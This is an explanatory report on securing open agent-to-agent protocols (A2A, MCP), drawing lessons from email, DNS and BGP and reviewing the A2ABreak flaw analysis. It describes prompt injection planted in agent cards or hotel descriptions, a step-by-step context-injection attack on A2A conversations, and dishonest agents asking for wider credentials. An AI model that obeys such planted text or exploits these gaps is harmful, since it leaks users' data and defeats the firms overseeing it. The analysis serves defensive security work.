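# Security and Oversight of Open Communication Protocols Between AI Agents

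## Agents, open protocols and what a shared standard changes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user or an organisation, such as searching a database, sending an email or booking a room. Some jobs need the help of agents that belong to someone else. An inter-agent protocol is a published set of rules for how agents from different makers find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. The protocol is open if anyone may read the rules and write software that follows them.

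The best-known open protocol for communication between agents is the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025. The related Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, and sometimes to other agents. With both protocols, an agent may receive text written by strangers, and one party can use another's logins, money or reputation. Most security problems in this field come from one of these two facts.

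The second fact makes it necessary to separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which determines what that caller may do. A travel agency's agent can prove its identity and still have no right to cancel other guests' bookings at a hotel. The official A2A library for the Go programming language, documented on pkg.go.dev, has separate errors for a request without valid credentials and a caller who lacks permission.

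In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent obeys it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. For example, a hotel's description could include an instruction for agents to rank that hotel first. No login check would catch this, since the hotel may be exactly the hotel it claims to be.

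### MCP for tools, A2A for other agents

An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools (functions it can call), resources (data it can read) and prompts (reusable templates for requests). *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, calls the link between an agent and its tools vertical and the link between two agents horizontal. The difference that matters for security is control. The application that hosts an agent has full control over the MCP server, but the agent at the other end of an A2A link is a peer with its own owner, model and tools.

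Rao Surapaneni, a vice president at Google Cloud, made much the same distinction on a panel that The Information covered. He said MCP works well for a single department with full access to its data and tools, while A2A is for work that crosses from one silo to another. In practice the two are used together. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that an agent that receives a job over A2A will call MCP servers to complete it. The division may also become less clear over time, since *The New MCP Roadmap*, by MCP's lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), lists "agentic messaging primitives" and agent identity among its priorities.

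Two other protocols appear often in the research literature. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives agents decentralised identifiers so that they can authenticate each other without a central authority. It also lets them agree on which communication standard to use for a given exchange. With Agora, agents negotiate the rules themselves in "protocol documents", which agents that have never met can reuse. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compared all four protocols and noted that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and defines no explicit threat model.

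### A conference trip with three agents

Suppose an employee asks the firm's assistant, Agent A, to arrange a trip to a conference. (Travel planning is one of the uses Google has published for A2A.) Agent A cannot book flights or hotels, so it delegates the job to Agent B, which belongs to a travel agency. Agent B books the flights and delegates the room booking to Agent C, which belongs to the hotel.

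The path from employee to A to B to C is a delegation chain, and each step is a hop. The last two hops run over A2A. On the hop from A to B, A is the client agent, which hands over a task, and B is the remote agent, which receives it. On the next hop, B is the client. The employee and the firm are A's principals, meaning the people or organisations on whose authority it acts.

| Agent | Owner | Information that reaches it | Information that does not |
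|---|---|---|---|
| A, the assistant | The employee's firm | The employee's request; the firm's calendar, travel policy and payment details, through MCP; B's description of itself, progress reports and results | B's reasoning, memory and tools; C's part in the job, unless B reports it |
| B, the travel agent | The travel agency | A's messages; the agency's booking systems; C's description of itself, progress reports and results | The firm's internal data, beyond what A sends; C's reasoning, memory and tools |
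| C, the room agent | The hotel | B's messages; the hotel's prices and free rooms | The employee, the firm and A, unless B mentions them |

No owner can see all three hops. The firm can record the first two, the agency the last two, and the hotel only the last. C can verify that B is B, but the protocol gives it no way to check that a real employee of a real firm wants the room. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, met a version of this problem inside their own assistant. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that A2A does not carry the identity of the person asking, though they would choose the protocol again.

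### The six stages of an exchange

Lotfi and colleagues divide an A2A exchange into discovery, authentication, initiation, task execution, interruption and termination. Each A2A hop goes through these stages separately, so the trip involves two exchanges, one nested in the other.

In discovery, A fetches B's agent card, the machine-readable file in which an A2A agent states its name, address, skills and login requirements. The default location is a fixed path on the agency's web domain, but A can also get the card from its own configuration or from a registry, which is a directory of agents. The specification defines no standard interface for registries, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 fields in the version 1.0 card. Eight are mandatory, including the name, a description, the list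 of addresses and the skills. The login requirements and a cryptographic signature are optional. Several fields hold ordinary prose, which A's language model reads when it chooses among agents. Ghumare advises developers to treat the sample requests under each skill more like product copy than documentation. This is sound commercial advice, but it means that the model may be reading text written to persuade it.

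The calling agent then authenticates using one of the methods listed on the card. B may accept an API key (a secret string), a certificate, or an access token, which is a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. The credentials are sent with the web connection, outside the A2A message, and apply only to that connection, so when B later contacts C, it logs in as B.

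To start the work, A sends a message made up of parts, each of which holds text, a file or structured data. B can respond with a message or a task. If A only wants to know whether the agency handles trips to Lisbon, B replies with a message and the exchange ends. For the trip itself, B creates a task, a unit of work with its own identifier, status and history. A context identifier links related tasks and messages, so a question A asks next week about luggage can join the same conversation.

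During execution, A waits while B works. Ghumare warns developers that the basic call blocks by default, staying open until the task ends or pauses unless A requests an immediate return. This is fine for a five-second answer but bad for a long job. For long jobs, A can request the status at intervals, hold a connection open for a stream of updates, or register a web address to which B posts them. The status shows that the task is "submitted" or "working", but not which tools B is using or that a hotel's agent is now involved, because A2A does not describe what happens inside B's process.

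B may interrupt the task if it needs information, such as which of two flights to book, or credentials, such as a payment approval. The protocol has a separate state for each. A supplies what B asked for or asks the employee, and work resumes. This loop is optional and can repeat without limit. It is the obvious place for a human to approve a purchase, but a dishonest remote agent could also use it to ask for more than the job requires.

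The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The results, here an itinerary and an invoice, arrive as artifacts, the protocol's term for a task's durable outputs. A finished task accepts no more messages, so if the employee wants a different room, A must open a new task.

Throughout the exchange, Agent B reveals none of its reasoning, memory or tools. A2A's designers deliberately chose this principle, called opaque execution. Version 0.2.1 of the specification, which the A2A Protocol project published in its first weeks, already lists among its goals that agents should work together without access to each other's internal state. The commercial case is strong, since a travel agency would hardly connect to clients who could read its supplier contracts and its instructions to its own model. Lotfi and colleagues accept that opacity protects intellectual property and makes work across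 vendors possible, but they object that the client then cannot verify what the remote agent does with the task, the data or the credentials it collects. An overseer at the employee's firm, like Agent A, has only a card, some messages, a status and an invoice to judge by.

### Who runs the protocols, and who uses them

The companies that created the two protocols have handed both to foundations. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. Version 1.0 of A2A, its first stable specification, appeared on 12 March 2026. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, and A2A moved there on 17 August 2026. By then the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according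 to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its main backers.

As of November 2026, Rijo lists 1.0.1 as A2A's stable version and 1.1 as a release candidate. MCP's latest specification dates from 28 July 2026, and no later one appears in the project's list of announcements, Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp*. That revision made MCP stateless. Each request is now self-contained, so a client no longer has to open a session before calling a tool.

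It is much harder to establish how many people use A2A than how many organisations endorse it. It launched with more than 50 supporters. Google counted more than 100 at the handover in June 2025, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 in April 2026. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), Google Cloud, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry have built in support. In one deployment, described in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. The messaging service WeChat was among the first large apps to connect.

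Supporting a protocol takes little effort, however, and all of these figures come from its promoters. The developer Dougherty (2026), who recommends A2A, wrote in September in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that it "continues to have low usage" and that even advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine. In the best independent measurement, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains for agent cards and found only 310 valid ones. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue by the directory APIs.io, counts 421 providers that serve a card, but it includes cards in outdated formats, whereas the researchers kept only those with every mandatory field of version 1.0. Neither count covers agents inside company networks or in private registries, and neither would include Huawei's phones. The public version of A2A, in which agents with no prior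 connection find each other through cards on the open web, is therefore still tiny. Use among partners who already know each other is probably larger, but nobody has published by how much.

MCP is used far more widely than A2A. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) mentions over 950 servers in the directory for its Claude models. Downloads overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but no plausible correction closes the gap with A2A. Interest in MCP has risen unevenly. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, the programmer Willison (2026) recalls that MCP lost ground once agents with a command line could do most of the same things more flexibly.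 Willison came back to it partly because MCP tools are easier to audit and control.

### What changes when everyone uses the same rules

The usual argument for a standard is that it reduces the number of adapters developers have to write. If N clients must work with M services and every service has its own interface, they may need up to N×M adapters. With a shared protocol, each client and each service needs only one, for a total of N+M. For 40 assistants and 60 services, that means 100 adapters instead of up to 2,400. Lotfi and colleagues make this argument for MCP, and it also applies to A2A, whose users previously wrote new code for every pair of agents. The formula slightly overstates the savings because standards change. By August 2026, almost all the field-level details in the 2025 A2A guides, including Ghumare's, were wrong.

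To write one of the old adapters, engineers at two firms had to talk to each other, and someone had to decide that the other side was fit to connect to. Lotfi and colleagues count "manually negotiated trust assumptions" among the burdens of the time before A2A, but the negotiation also served as an unplanned check. An agent can now fetch an unfamiliar agent's card, read it and decide whether to hire that agent, all without human review, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues emphasise. A firm can restore the check with a list of approved agents, but it then loses some of the openness that made the protocol attractive.

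A shared standard also changes how mistakes spread. A bug in a private adapter endangers two firms, but a gap in a specification passes to every implementation that follows it, and conformance tests will not find it because the software complies with the specification. Fixes spread the same way and sometimes introduce new problems, as with MCP's July revision. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis by Akamai, a network and security company, which credits the revision with removing several risks in the protocol itself and making a stronger login standard mandatory. Akamai also warns that the client now holds data about the state of a job, which an attacker could alter to hijack a workflow.

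The largest gain for an overseer is probably a common format. Many organisations route their agents' traffic through a gateway, a server that can check, record or block it. With private formats, a gateway needs separate code to interpret each one. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's notes on the release candidate, the July revision puts the type of each MCP request in a standard header, so a gateway can route traffic without inspecting the contents of every message. One monitoring tool can then serve thousands of deployments. Akamai also identified the risk that the header may not match the message body, in which case a gateway that relies on the header alone can let through a request it should have stopped.

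A fix to the standard also doesn't reach a deployment until the operator upgrades, and A2A makes it easy to put that off. An agent can offer both version 1.0 and the older 0.3 on the same agent card, and a request that doesn't specify a version is treated as 0.3. This helps firms with older software, but it also means that a weakness removed in version 1.0 can remain exploitable for as long as the operator keeps the old address open.

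## How earlier Internet protocols were secured after they had spread

The operators of older Internet protocols have put off security upgrades for decades. Email, the domain name system and Internet routing all date from the 1980s, when many of the people who ran the network knew one another. Machines using these protocols accepted claims from strangers without checking them, and the protocols spread around the world in that form. Engineers then had to add checks to systems that nobody could switch off. Their progress depended more on who had to pay for the checks than on how good the checks were.

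### Email: any sender could use any name

The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), published in 1982, defines how one mail server sends a message to another. Each message has two sender addresses. Servers use the envelope address to return undeliverable mail, while the reader sees the address on the "From" line. Under the original rules, a sender could write anything for either. That did little harm among universities, but by the mid-2000s most of the world's email was spam, and criminals routinely emailed people posing as their bank.

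Security was added to email in parts. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), from 2006, lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiver looks up the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the connecting server is on the list. The check fails when someone forwards a message, since the forwarding server is not on the list, and it ignores the "From" line.

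Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), from 2007, the sending server digitally signs the body and some of the headers with a private key, and receivers find the matching public key in the domain's public records. A valid signature shows that the domain vouched for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The signature usually survives forwarding. But the signing domain doesn't have to be the one on the "From" line, so a fraudster could pass both checks with their own domain and still display the bank's address to the reader.

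In 2012, a group of companies including Google, Yahoo and PayPal introduced DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), which closes that gap by requiring the domain on the "From" line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also states whether receivers should take no action on messages that fail, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

Email authentication was voluntary, and domain owners had good reason to hesitate. A large company's mail comes from many sources, such as a payroll service and a newsletter tool, and a strict policy loses real messages if the company forgets to list one of these sources. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced requirements for bulk senders that took effect in February 2024. Anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses now needs SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record. Microsoft imposed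 similar rules on its consumer mail service in 2025. Google reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 65%.

By 2025 roughly half of large email domains had a DMARC record. However, the bulk-sender rules let domain owners publish a record without asking receivers to act on failures, and many did only that. The mailbox providers got senders to identify themselves, but many senders still did not forbid impersonation.

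### Domain names: the first plausible answer won

The domain name system (DNS), designed in 1983, translates names such as a bank's web address into the numerical addresses that computers use. A user's computer sends its question to a resolver, a server usually run by the Internet provider. The resolver gets the answer from the servers responsible for that domain and keeps a copy in its cache for a set time.

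A resolver originally had little way to tell who had sent an answer. It put a 16-bit number in each question and accepted the first reply that repeated it. In an attack called cache poisoning, an attacker could plant a false address in the resolver's cache by sending a forged reply with the right number that arrived before the real one. Every customer of that resolver would then go to the attacker's server.

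Sixteen bits allow 65,536 values. An attacker who can deliver 100 forged replies, each with a different number, before the real answer arrives has about a 1 in 655 chance of success. Many engineers found that tolerable because an attacker who failed had to wait to try again. The resolver stored the real answer, often for a day, and would not send another query until it expired.

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker makes the resolver look up names that do not exist, such as random letters in front of the bank's domain. Each name is new, so each lookup starts a new race. The forged reply also includes a false address for the server that answers for the whole domain, and the resolver accepts that address because it concerns the domain in the query. At ten races a second, an attacker with a 1 in 655 chance of winning each race succeeds in about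 a minute on average.

Software makers prepared a fix in secret and released it together on 8 July 2008. Resolvers began to send each question from a randomly chosen port (a numbered channel on the machine), so a forger also had to guess the port, which raised the number of possible combinations to as many as four billion. The fix spread quickly. Any provider that installed it protected its own customers at once, whatever other providers did.

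Random ports make forgery harder, but they do not prove that an answer is genuine. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) can prove it. The owner of a domain signs its records, and the domain above it (.com, for example) publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key. The root of the system does the same for .com. A resolver can follow this chain from the root down to a single answer. Engineers published the first DNSSEC specification in 1997 and a workable version in 2005, but the root had no signature until 2010.

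By 2025 roughly a third of Internet users had a resolver that checked signatures, but only about one in twenty .com names was signed. Signing a domain doesn't benefit its owner unless resolvers check the signature, and it adds a new risk, because an expired signature makes the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver does check. Random ports had also removed the immediate need for signatures, and web certificates catch many of the same attacks in the browser. In contrast, more than half of the names under .nl and .se, where the registries offered discounts for signing, are now signed.

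### Routing: any network could claim any address

The Internet consists of separately run networks. The *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counted 78,756 of them in June 2026. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to exchange information about where to send traffic. A network announces the blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on, each adding its own identifying number to the path listed there. BGP does not check whether the network at the start of the path has any right to the addresses. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block.

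On 24 February 2008, a false route announcement took YouTube offline for much of the world. *YouTube Hijacking*, an account by the European address registry RIPE NCC, gives the timeline. Pakistan wanted to block the site. YouTube was announcing a range of 1,024 addresses, and at 18:47 UTC Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them as its own. Its upstream provider, PCCW Global, passed the claim to the rest of the Internet, and within two minutes the false route had spread as far as it would go. YouTube took 80 minutes to respond by announcing the same 256 addresses. It then announced them again as two ranges of 128, which routers preferred because they were smaller. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the routes. RIPE NCC notes that proper configuration stops such announcements from spreading, which implies that PCCW could have filtered out the false claim.

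The repair is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) dates its core specification to 2012. The holder of an address block publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce it and sets the smallest piece of the block that network may announce. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Next Hop* that routers can then sort announcements into three groups. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if records cover its addresses but none matches, and unknown if no record covers them. A record for YouTube's block would have made Pakistan Telecom's announcement invalid. Each operator decides whether to reject an invalid route, give it a lower preference or use it anyway.

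The signing half of RPKI has gone well. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported that on 1 May 2024 signed records covered a majority of routes for IPv4, the older and more common type of address, for the first time. In June 2026, 67% had valid records, according to APNIC's routing table report. China had been the largest holdout. According to *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network monitoring company Kentik, the national registry began publishing records for the big carriers in April 2026 and raised the country's coverage from 4% to 81% in under four months. Most of that growth came from a handful of very large records.

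Many networks do not check routes, but the checking that others do still limits how far invalid routes spread. *Beyond Origin Validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no validation and only 12.3% had full protection. Yet Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet. Both can be true because some networks are much larger than others, and when a large carrier drops a false route, the smaller networks behind it get some protection without doing anything. Tian and colleagues tested where traffic goes by sending 169.5 million probes between April and July 2026 to addresses under IPv6, the newer addressing system. Where another route existed, fewer than 10% of the probes went only towards the invalid origin, compared with about a quarter where there was no alternative.

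RPKI checks only the network listed as a route's origin, so an attacker can pass the check by listing the legitimate network. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), a vendor's article, describes the theft of about $235,000 from users of Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service, in August 2022. The attacker announced a block of Amazon's addresses with an Amazon network number as the origin, so every validator would have marked the route valid. Loose records make this easier. Everywan, a network operator, examined a 33-hour hijack in August 2026 in which the false route also passed validation. The holder's record covered 65,536 addresses and allowed announcements of as few as 256. The record became stricter two days after the hijack ended.

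Routers can catch a forged origin only if they also check the path. BGPsec, a 2017 standard, has every network sign its own step, but a single network that does not take part removes the security information for every network after it. Servillo and colleagues call it "essentially undeployed". Under a lighter scheme called ASPA, each network only has to publish a signed list of its providers. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found such lists for about 0.5% of networks at the start of 2026. By late July, eighteen years after the YouTube hijack, the share had grown to 2.54%, according to Ipregistry.

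### The economics of an optional safeguard

These protocols all spread despite being insecure. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, studied a series of cases for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the Internet. They concluded that security flaws do not seem to limit a protocol's early success, because attackers ignore it until it has enough users to be worth attacking. Flaws are therefore easiest to fix while a protocol has few users, but hardly anyone sees the need at that stage.

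Adding security later is difficult mostly because the protection depends on how many parties on both sides adopt it. DNSSEC and RPKI protect an exchange only if one party signs and another checks. If a share *s* of parties sign and a share *c* check, independently of each other, the protected share of exchanges is *s* × *c*. With 10% on each side, that is 1%, and the first party to sign protects nothing. Cloudflare, a large network operator, makes the same point about RPKI and adds that low adoption therefore discourages further adoption. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), another paper for the Internet Architecture Board, concludes that where the benefits of a change depend on others making it too, the natural incentive is to delay.

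Random ports avoided this problem because the operator who did the work got the benefit. SSH, a tool for logging in to remote machines securely, also avoided it. Thaler and Aboba say SSH beat its rivals partly because it needed no central key server.

According to *Are We Actually There?* (Shulman, Vogel and Waidner, 2026), a White House roadmap of September 2024 called RPKI mature and attributed the main obstacles to a lack of understanding and a lack of priority rather than to incentives. China's sudden jump gives this view some support, because the work evidently wasn't very hard once somebody decided to do it. But Servillo and colleagues offer a reason why so few people decide to: "The costs are individual, and the benefits are collective." A network that validates spends its own staff time partly to protect other people's addresses, so it is unsurprising that the job stays a low priority.

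Optional checks also stay optional because software adapts to whatever its peers tolerate. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) describes two stable outcomes. If most existing software rejects faulty input, developers of new software have to fix its errors before it can connect to anything. If most existing software accepts faulty input, those developers never find out about the errors, and all later software has to accept them too. Thomson and Schinazi think tolerance does the most damage in a protocol's early years, because the quirks of the first implementations can affect all the rest.

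When routers tolerate malformed messages, they can pass them on to others that do not, as in an incident Servillo and colleagues describe. On 20 May 2025 a network sent out a BGP update with one corrupted field. Some routers discarded the field, but others, along with servers at several exchange points, passed it on intact until it reached routers of a make that responded by dropping their connections. This caused more than 150,000 updates within ten seconds and brief disconnections at Starlink and Disney, among others. The routers that relayed the bad message were unharmed, so their operators had little reason to notice.

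Thomson and Schinazi propose checking strictly for compliance, and even deliberately excluding software that does not comply. This requires an enforcer too large for others to ignore. A small mail provider that rejected unauthenticated messages would mostly have annoyed its own customers, but senders needed to reach Gmail users. It probably helped that Google and Yahoo acted together. Thaler notes that companies hesitate to make changes that might break things for some users, because they fear losing those users to competitors, and that an outside body can help by getting competitors to switch at the same time. The Internet Society did this for the launch of IPv6 in 2012.

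Attackers can still exploit an old protocol's weaknesses while systems are moving to its replacement. Thaler estimates that running two protocols side by side doubles the attack surface, since an attacker can choose the weaker one or pretend not to support the stronger one. A2A agents that offer both version 1.0 and version 0.3 now face this risk.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

The signature on an A2A agent card likewise depends on adoption by both sides. A travel agency gains little by signing its card until clients refuse unsigned ones, and a client that refuses them today will find few agents to use. Agent protocols may also face the same problem as BGPsec. In the conference trip, Agent A can authenticate Agent B, much as RPKI can confirm an origin, but it can't similarly check the agents further along the chain. Any scheme in which each agent signs its step of a delegation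 chain will have to handle chains where an agent in the middle doesn't sign.

In other respects, agent protocols start from a better position than SMTP, whose designers had no comparable security standards to build on. When agents connect across the Internet, A2A and MCP both run over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, and both can use OAuth, an established standard for issuing access tokens. If a forged DNS answer or a hijacked route sends an agent to the wrong server, that server will usually lack the right certificate, and the connection will fail.

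Both protocols also now belong to one foundation, and their maintainers can revise them within months. This is less of an advantage than it seems, because writing the standards was seldom what delayed securing the earlier protocols. Those protocols also had a responsible body, since the IETF has long maintained the standards for email, domain names and routing. DNSSEC was specified thirteen years before the DNS root was signed.

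The concentration of platforms among a few big cloud companies probably matters more. Any of those that support A2A could refuse unsigned cards or outdated versions on its own platform, as mailbox providers did with bulk mail. A2A is also still so little used on the open web that strict rules would break very little. MCP is far more widely used, so strict rules would now break more there.

The comparison with earlier protocols is weakest on the content of messages. SPF, DKIM and DMARC establish which domain sent a message, but spammers soon learned to register their own domains and pass all three checks. Email remained usable because filters removed most of the junk and a person read what was left. A person who gets a strange request in an authenticated message can ignore it or call the sender, whereas an agent may do what the text tells it to. The nearest precedent in email is perhaps the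 Morris worm of 1988, which spread partly through a mail program that would run commands sent to it. Programmers could fix that program by removing the feature, but they can't remove a language model's ability to follow instructions in text, because that is what makes it useful.

*From MCP to Secure MCP* (Zafar, 2026) applies this history to MCP. Zafar writes that Internet protocols are usually released once they work and secured once adoption makes the risk impossible to ignore, as happened when the web moved to HTTPS. But Zafar argues that even a hardened MCP would leave deployments open to attack, because an attacker can work through the material an agent reads or the tools it may call. Zafar works for a company that sells security testing, so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument holds regardless, because a hotel that passes every identity check can still plant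 an instruction in its own description.

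## Working out what a specification guarantees

Suppose another customer of the travel agency tries to read the firm's booking. Whether Agent B has to refuse depends on what the A2A specification says and how binding its rules are. Writers of open standards show how binding a rule is with words that the IETF defined in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers can set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option that an agent can leave out and still comply fully.

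### Finding the rule behind each property

One way to assess a protocol's security is to list the properties a user needs, find the rule that provides each one and note how strong that rule is. The table does this for some properties the employee's firm would want when it deals with Agent B, using version 1.0.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

| What the firm wants | What the specification provides | Strength |
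|---|---|---|
| Callers without valid credentials get nowhere | Servers reject their requests | MUST |
| Other clients cannot list the firm's tasks | A list contains only tasks the caller may see | MUST |
| Fake progress reports do not fool Agent A | Clients verify where a posted update came from | SHOULD |
| Sending a request twice does not book two flights | Agents can use the message's identifier to spot duplicates | MAY |
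| Important messages stay on record | Agents can keep them in the task's history | MAY |
| Other clients cannot enter the firm's conversation | No specific rule | None |

Even rules marked MUST need careful reading, because they can conflict. If a client requests a task that another user created, one passage requires a permission error, while another requires the error for a task that doesn't exist. A permission error would reveal to an unauthorized client that the task exists, which a third passage forbids.

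The last and hardest step is to ask whether an attacker who obeys every rule can still succeed.

### A2ABreak's search for flaws in the rules

In A2ABreak, published in September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues ask that question of the whole of A2A 1.0. Their attacker has a valid login, knows the specification and sends only messages the specification permits. The attacker can be a client, a remote agent or an agent in the middle of a chain. They assume that every party follows every MUST and SHOULD and switches on every optional safeguard, such as signatures on agent cards. This assumption makes the test much stricter, because a weakness doesn't count if an optional safeguard would have stopped it.

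The researchers used language models for most of the reading. One pass extracted the specification's definitions, such as the states a task can be in, and another extracted every sentence containing a word like MUST or MAY. After merging the results and checking them against the original text, the researchers had 929 statements. Only 283 of these described a change from one situation to another, for example from "working" to "input required". The researchers used those 283 to build a finite-state machine, a map of the situations an exchange can be in and the permitted moves between them. The final map has 37 states and 76 transitions.

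A model then searched the map for possible flaws, such as a sensitive move that requires no permission check. A candidate counted as a flaw only if an attacker could violate one of the specification's security goals while following its rules, and a missing rule would have blocked the attack. Another automated stage tried to refute each candidate, and three of the researchers spent about 15 minutes or less reviewing each one that remained. A single run cost about $41 in model fees. Earlier work on mobile phone protocols had required about 2,800 hours of expert annotation.

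The researchers confirmed 11 flaws:

| Stage | Flaw | What can go wrong | What it endangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent advertises skills it does not have | Secrecy, correctness |
| Discovery | Gap in trust for signing keys | A valid signature comes from a key nobody has reason to trust | Secrecy |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | A client enters another client's conversation | Secrecy, correctness |
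| Execution | Leakage after revocation | An open stream of updates continues after the client loses its access | Secrecy |
| Execution | Gap in artifact integrity | A result that arrives in pieces is altered or incomplete | Correctness |
| Execution | Concurrent access | A task changes between the moment of a check and the action that relies on it | Correctness, secrecy |
| Execution | Unverified web address for updates | An agent posts updates to an address that nobody has verified | Availability, secrecy |
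| Interruption | Widened scope | A request for credentials asks for more than the task needs | Secrecy, correctness |
| Interruption | Identity lost over several hops | Nobody can tell who originally asked, or which agent wants the credentials | Secrecy |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for one another forever | Availability |
| Interruption | No timeout | A paused task never ends | Availability |

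None of the flaws is in the authentication stage, where A2A relies most on older web standards. Four are in the interruption stage, the smallest of the six in the model, so the number of pages about a stage would have been a poor guide to its risk.

### A conversation without an owner

Context injection follows from the empty row in the first table. An agent may use a context identifier to remember what was said earlier in a conversation. Suppose Agent A and Agent B have been planning the trip in a conversation with the identifier X, and another customer of the agency has learned X.

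1. The other customer's agent logs in to B under its own name, which it has every right to do.
2. It sends a message with the identifier X and no task identifier. The specification lets clients do this to start a new task in an existing conversation.
3. B must reject a message whose task belongs to a different conversation. This message names no task, so nothing conflicts and B accepts it.
4. B opens a new task in conversation X. Its language model reads the history, including the employee's dates, preferences and approvals, and uses it to answer the newcomer.
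5. The newcomer's messages become part of the history. When A next asks for a change to the booking, B's model reads them along with everything else.

The attacker can therefore obtain leaked information, influence later results, and return to the same conversation repeatedly. The only real obstacle is learning the identifier. The specification's rules on context identifiers don't require them to be secret or hard to guess, and software routinely logs such strings.

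Lotfi and colleagues propose that each conversation belong to the client that started it. An agent would have to reject messages from anyone else unless the owner had agreed to share the conversation. To test this, they described A2A's existing protections in Alloy, a language for checking designs by computer. The checker found a sequence of steps that broke the ownership property, but found none after they added the proposed rule. They modelled two other flaws, false skill claims and lost identity, with the same result.

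### How much the numbers show

The search produced 17 candidates over five runs, and the automated refutation stage rejected only one. The human reviewers, who were study authors rather than outside experts, then removed a duplicate and rejected four more because existing rules already prevented those attacks. That left 11 real flaws among 15 distinct candidates, a precision of 73.3%.

Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, but this score assumes that their search missed no flaws. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, F1 is 84.6% only if recall is 100%: 2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) = 0.846. Nobody knows how many flaws A2A has, so the actual recall is unknown.

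There is some reason to think the search missed attacks. The researchers tested their map-building method on a benchmark of 14 protocols with manually checked maps, which two of them had helped create. The method recovered every state and transition of TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic. Across all 14 protocols, it found 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even when a language model matched names that were worded differently. If the map of A2A has similar gaps, the search would have missed some attacks that depend on the missing states or transitions.

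For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues gave the specification to Claude Opus 4.6 without a map and asked for attacks. Two runs produced nine candidates, and all nine failed verification, mostly because the model had overlooked a rule that prevented the attack. This suggests that the map helps a good deal. It doesn't establish their conclusion that a map is essential, because they tried only one model and gave it two runs, compared with five for their own method.

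### Gap or deliberate choice

The results also depend on how one interprets a specification's silence. Lotfi and colleagues told their models that vaguely leaving a matter to implementers doesn't count as deliberately excluding it. People who maintain A2A software consider at least one of these silences intentional. In March 2026, six months before A2ABreak described the weakness in context identifiers as new, a developer with the username amit-raut reported it and proposed adding an optional ownership check to A2A's official Python library. A reviewer with the username mikeas1 replied that authorisation for a context is "entirely up to the agent developer". Another reviewer, ishymko, explained that the library tracks who owns tasks because it stores them, but it only passes context identifiers on to the developer's own code, which can identify the caller and do its own check.

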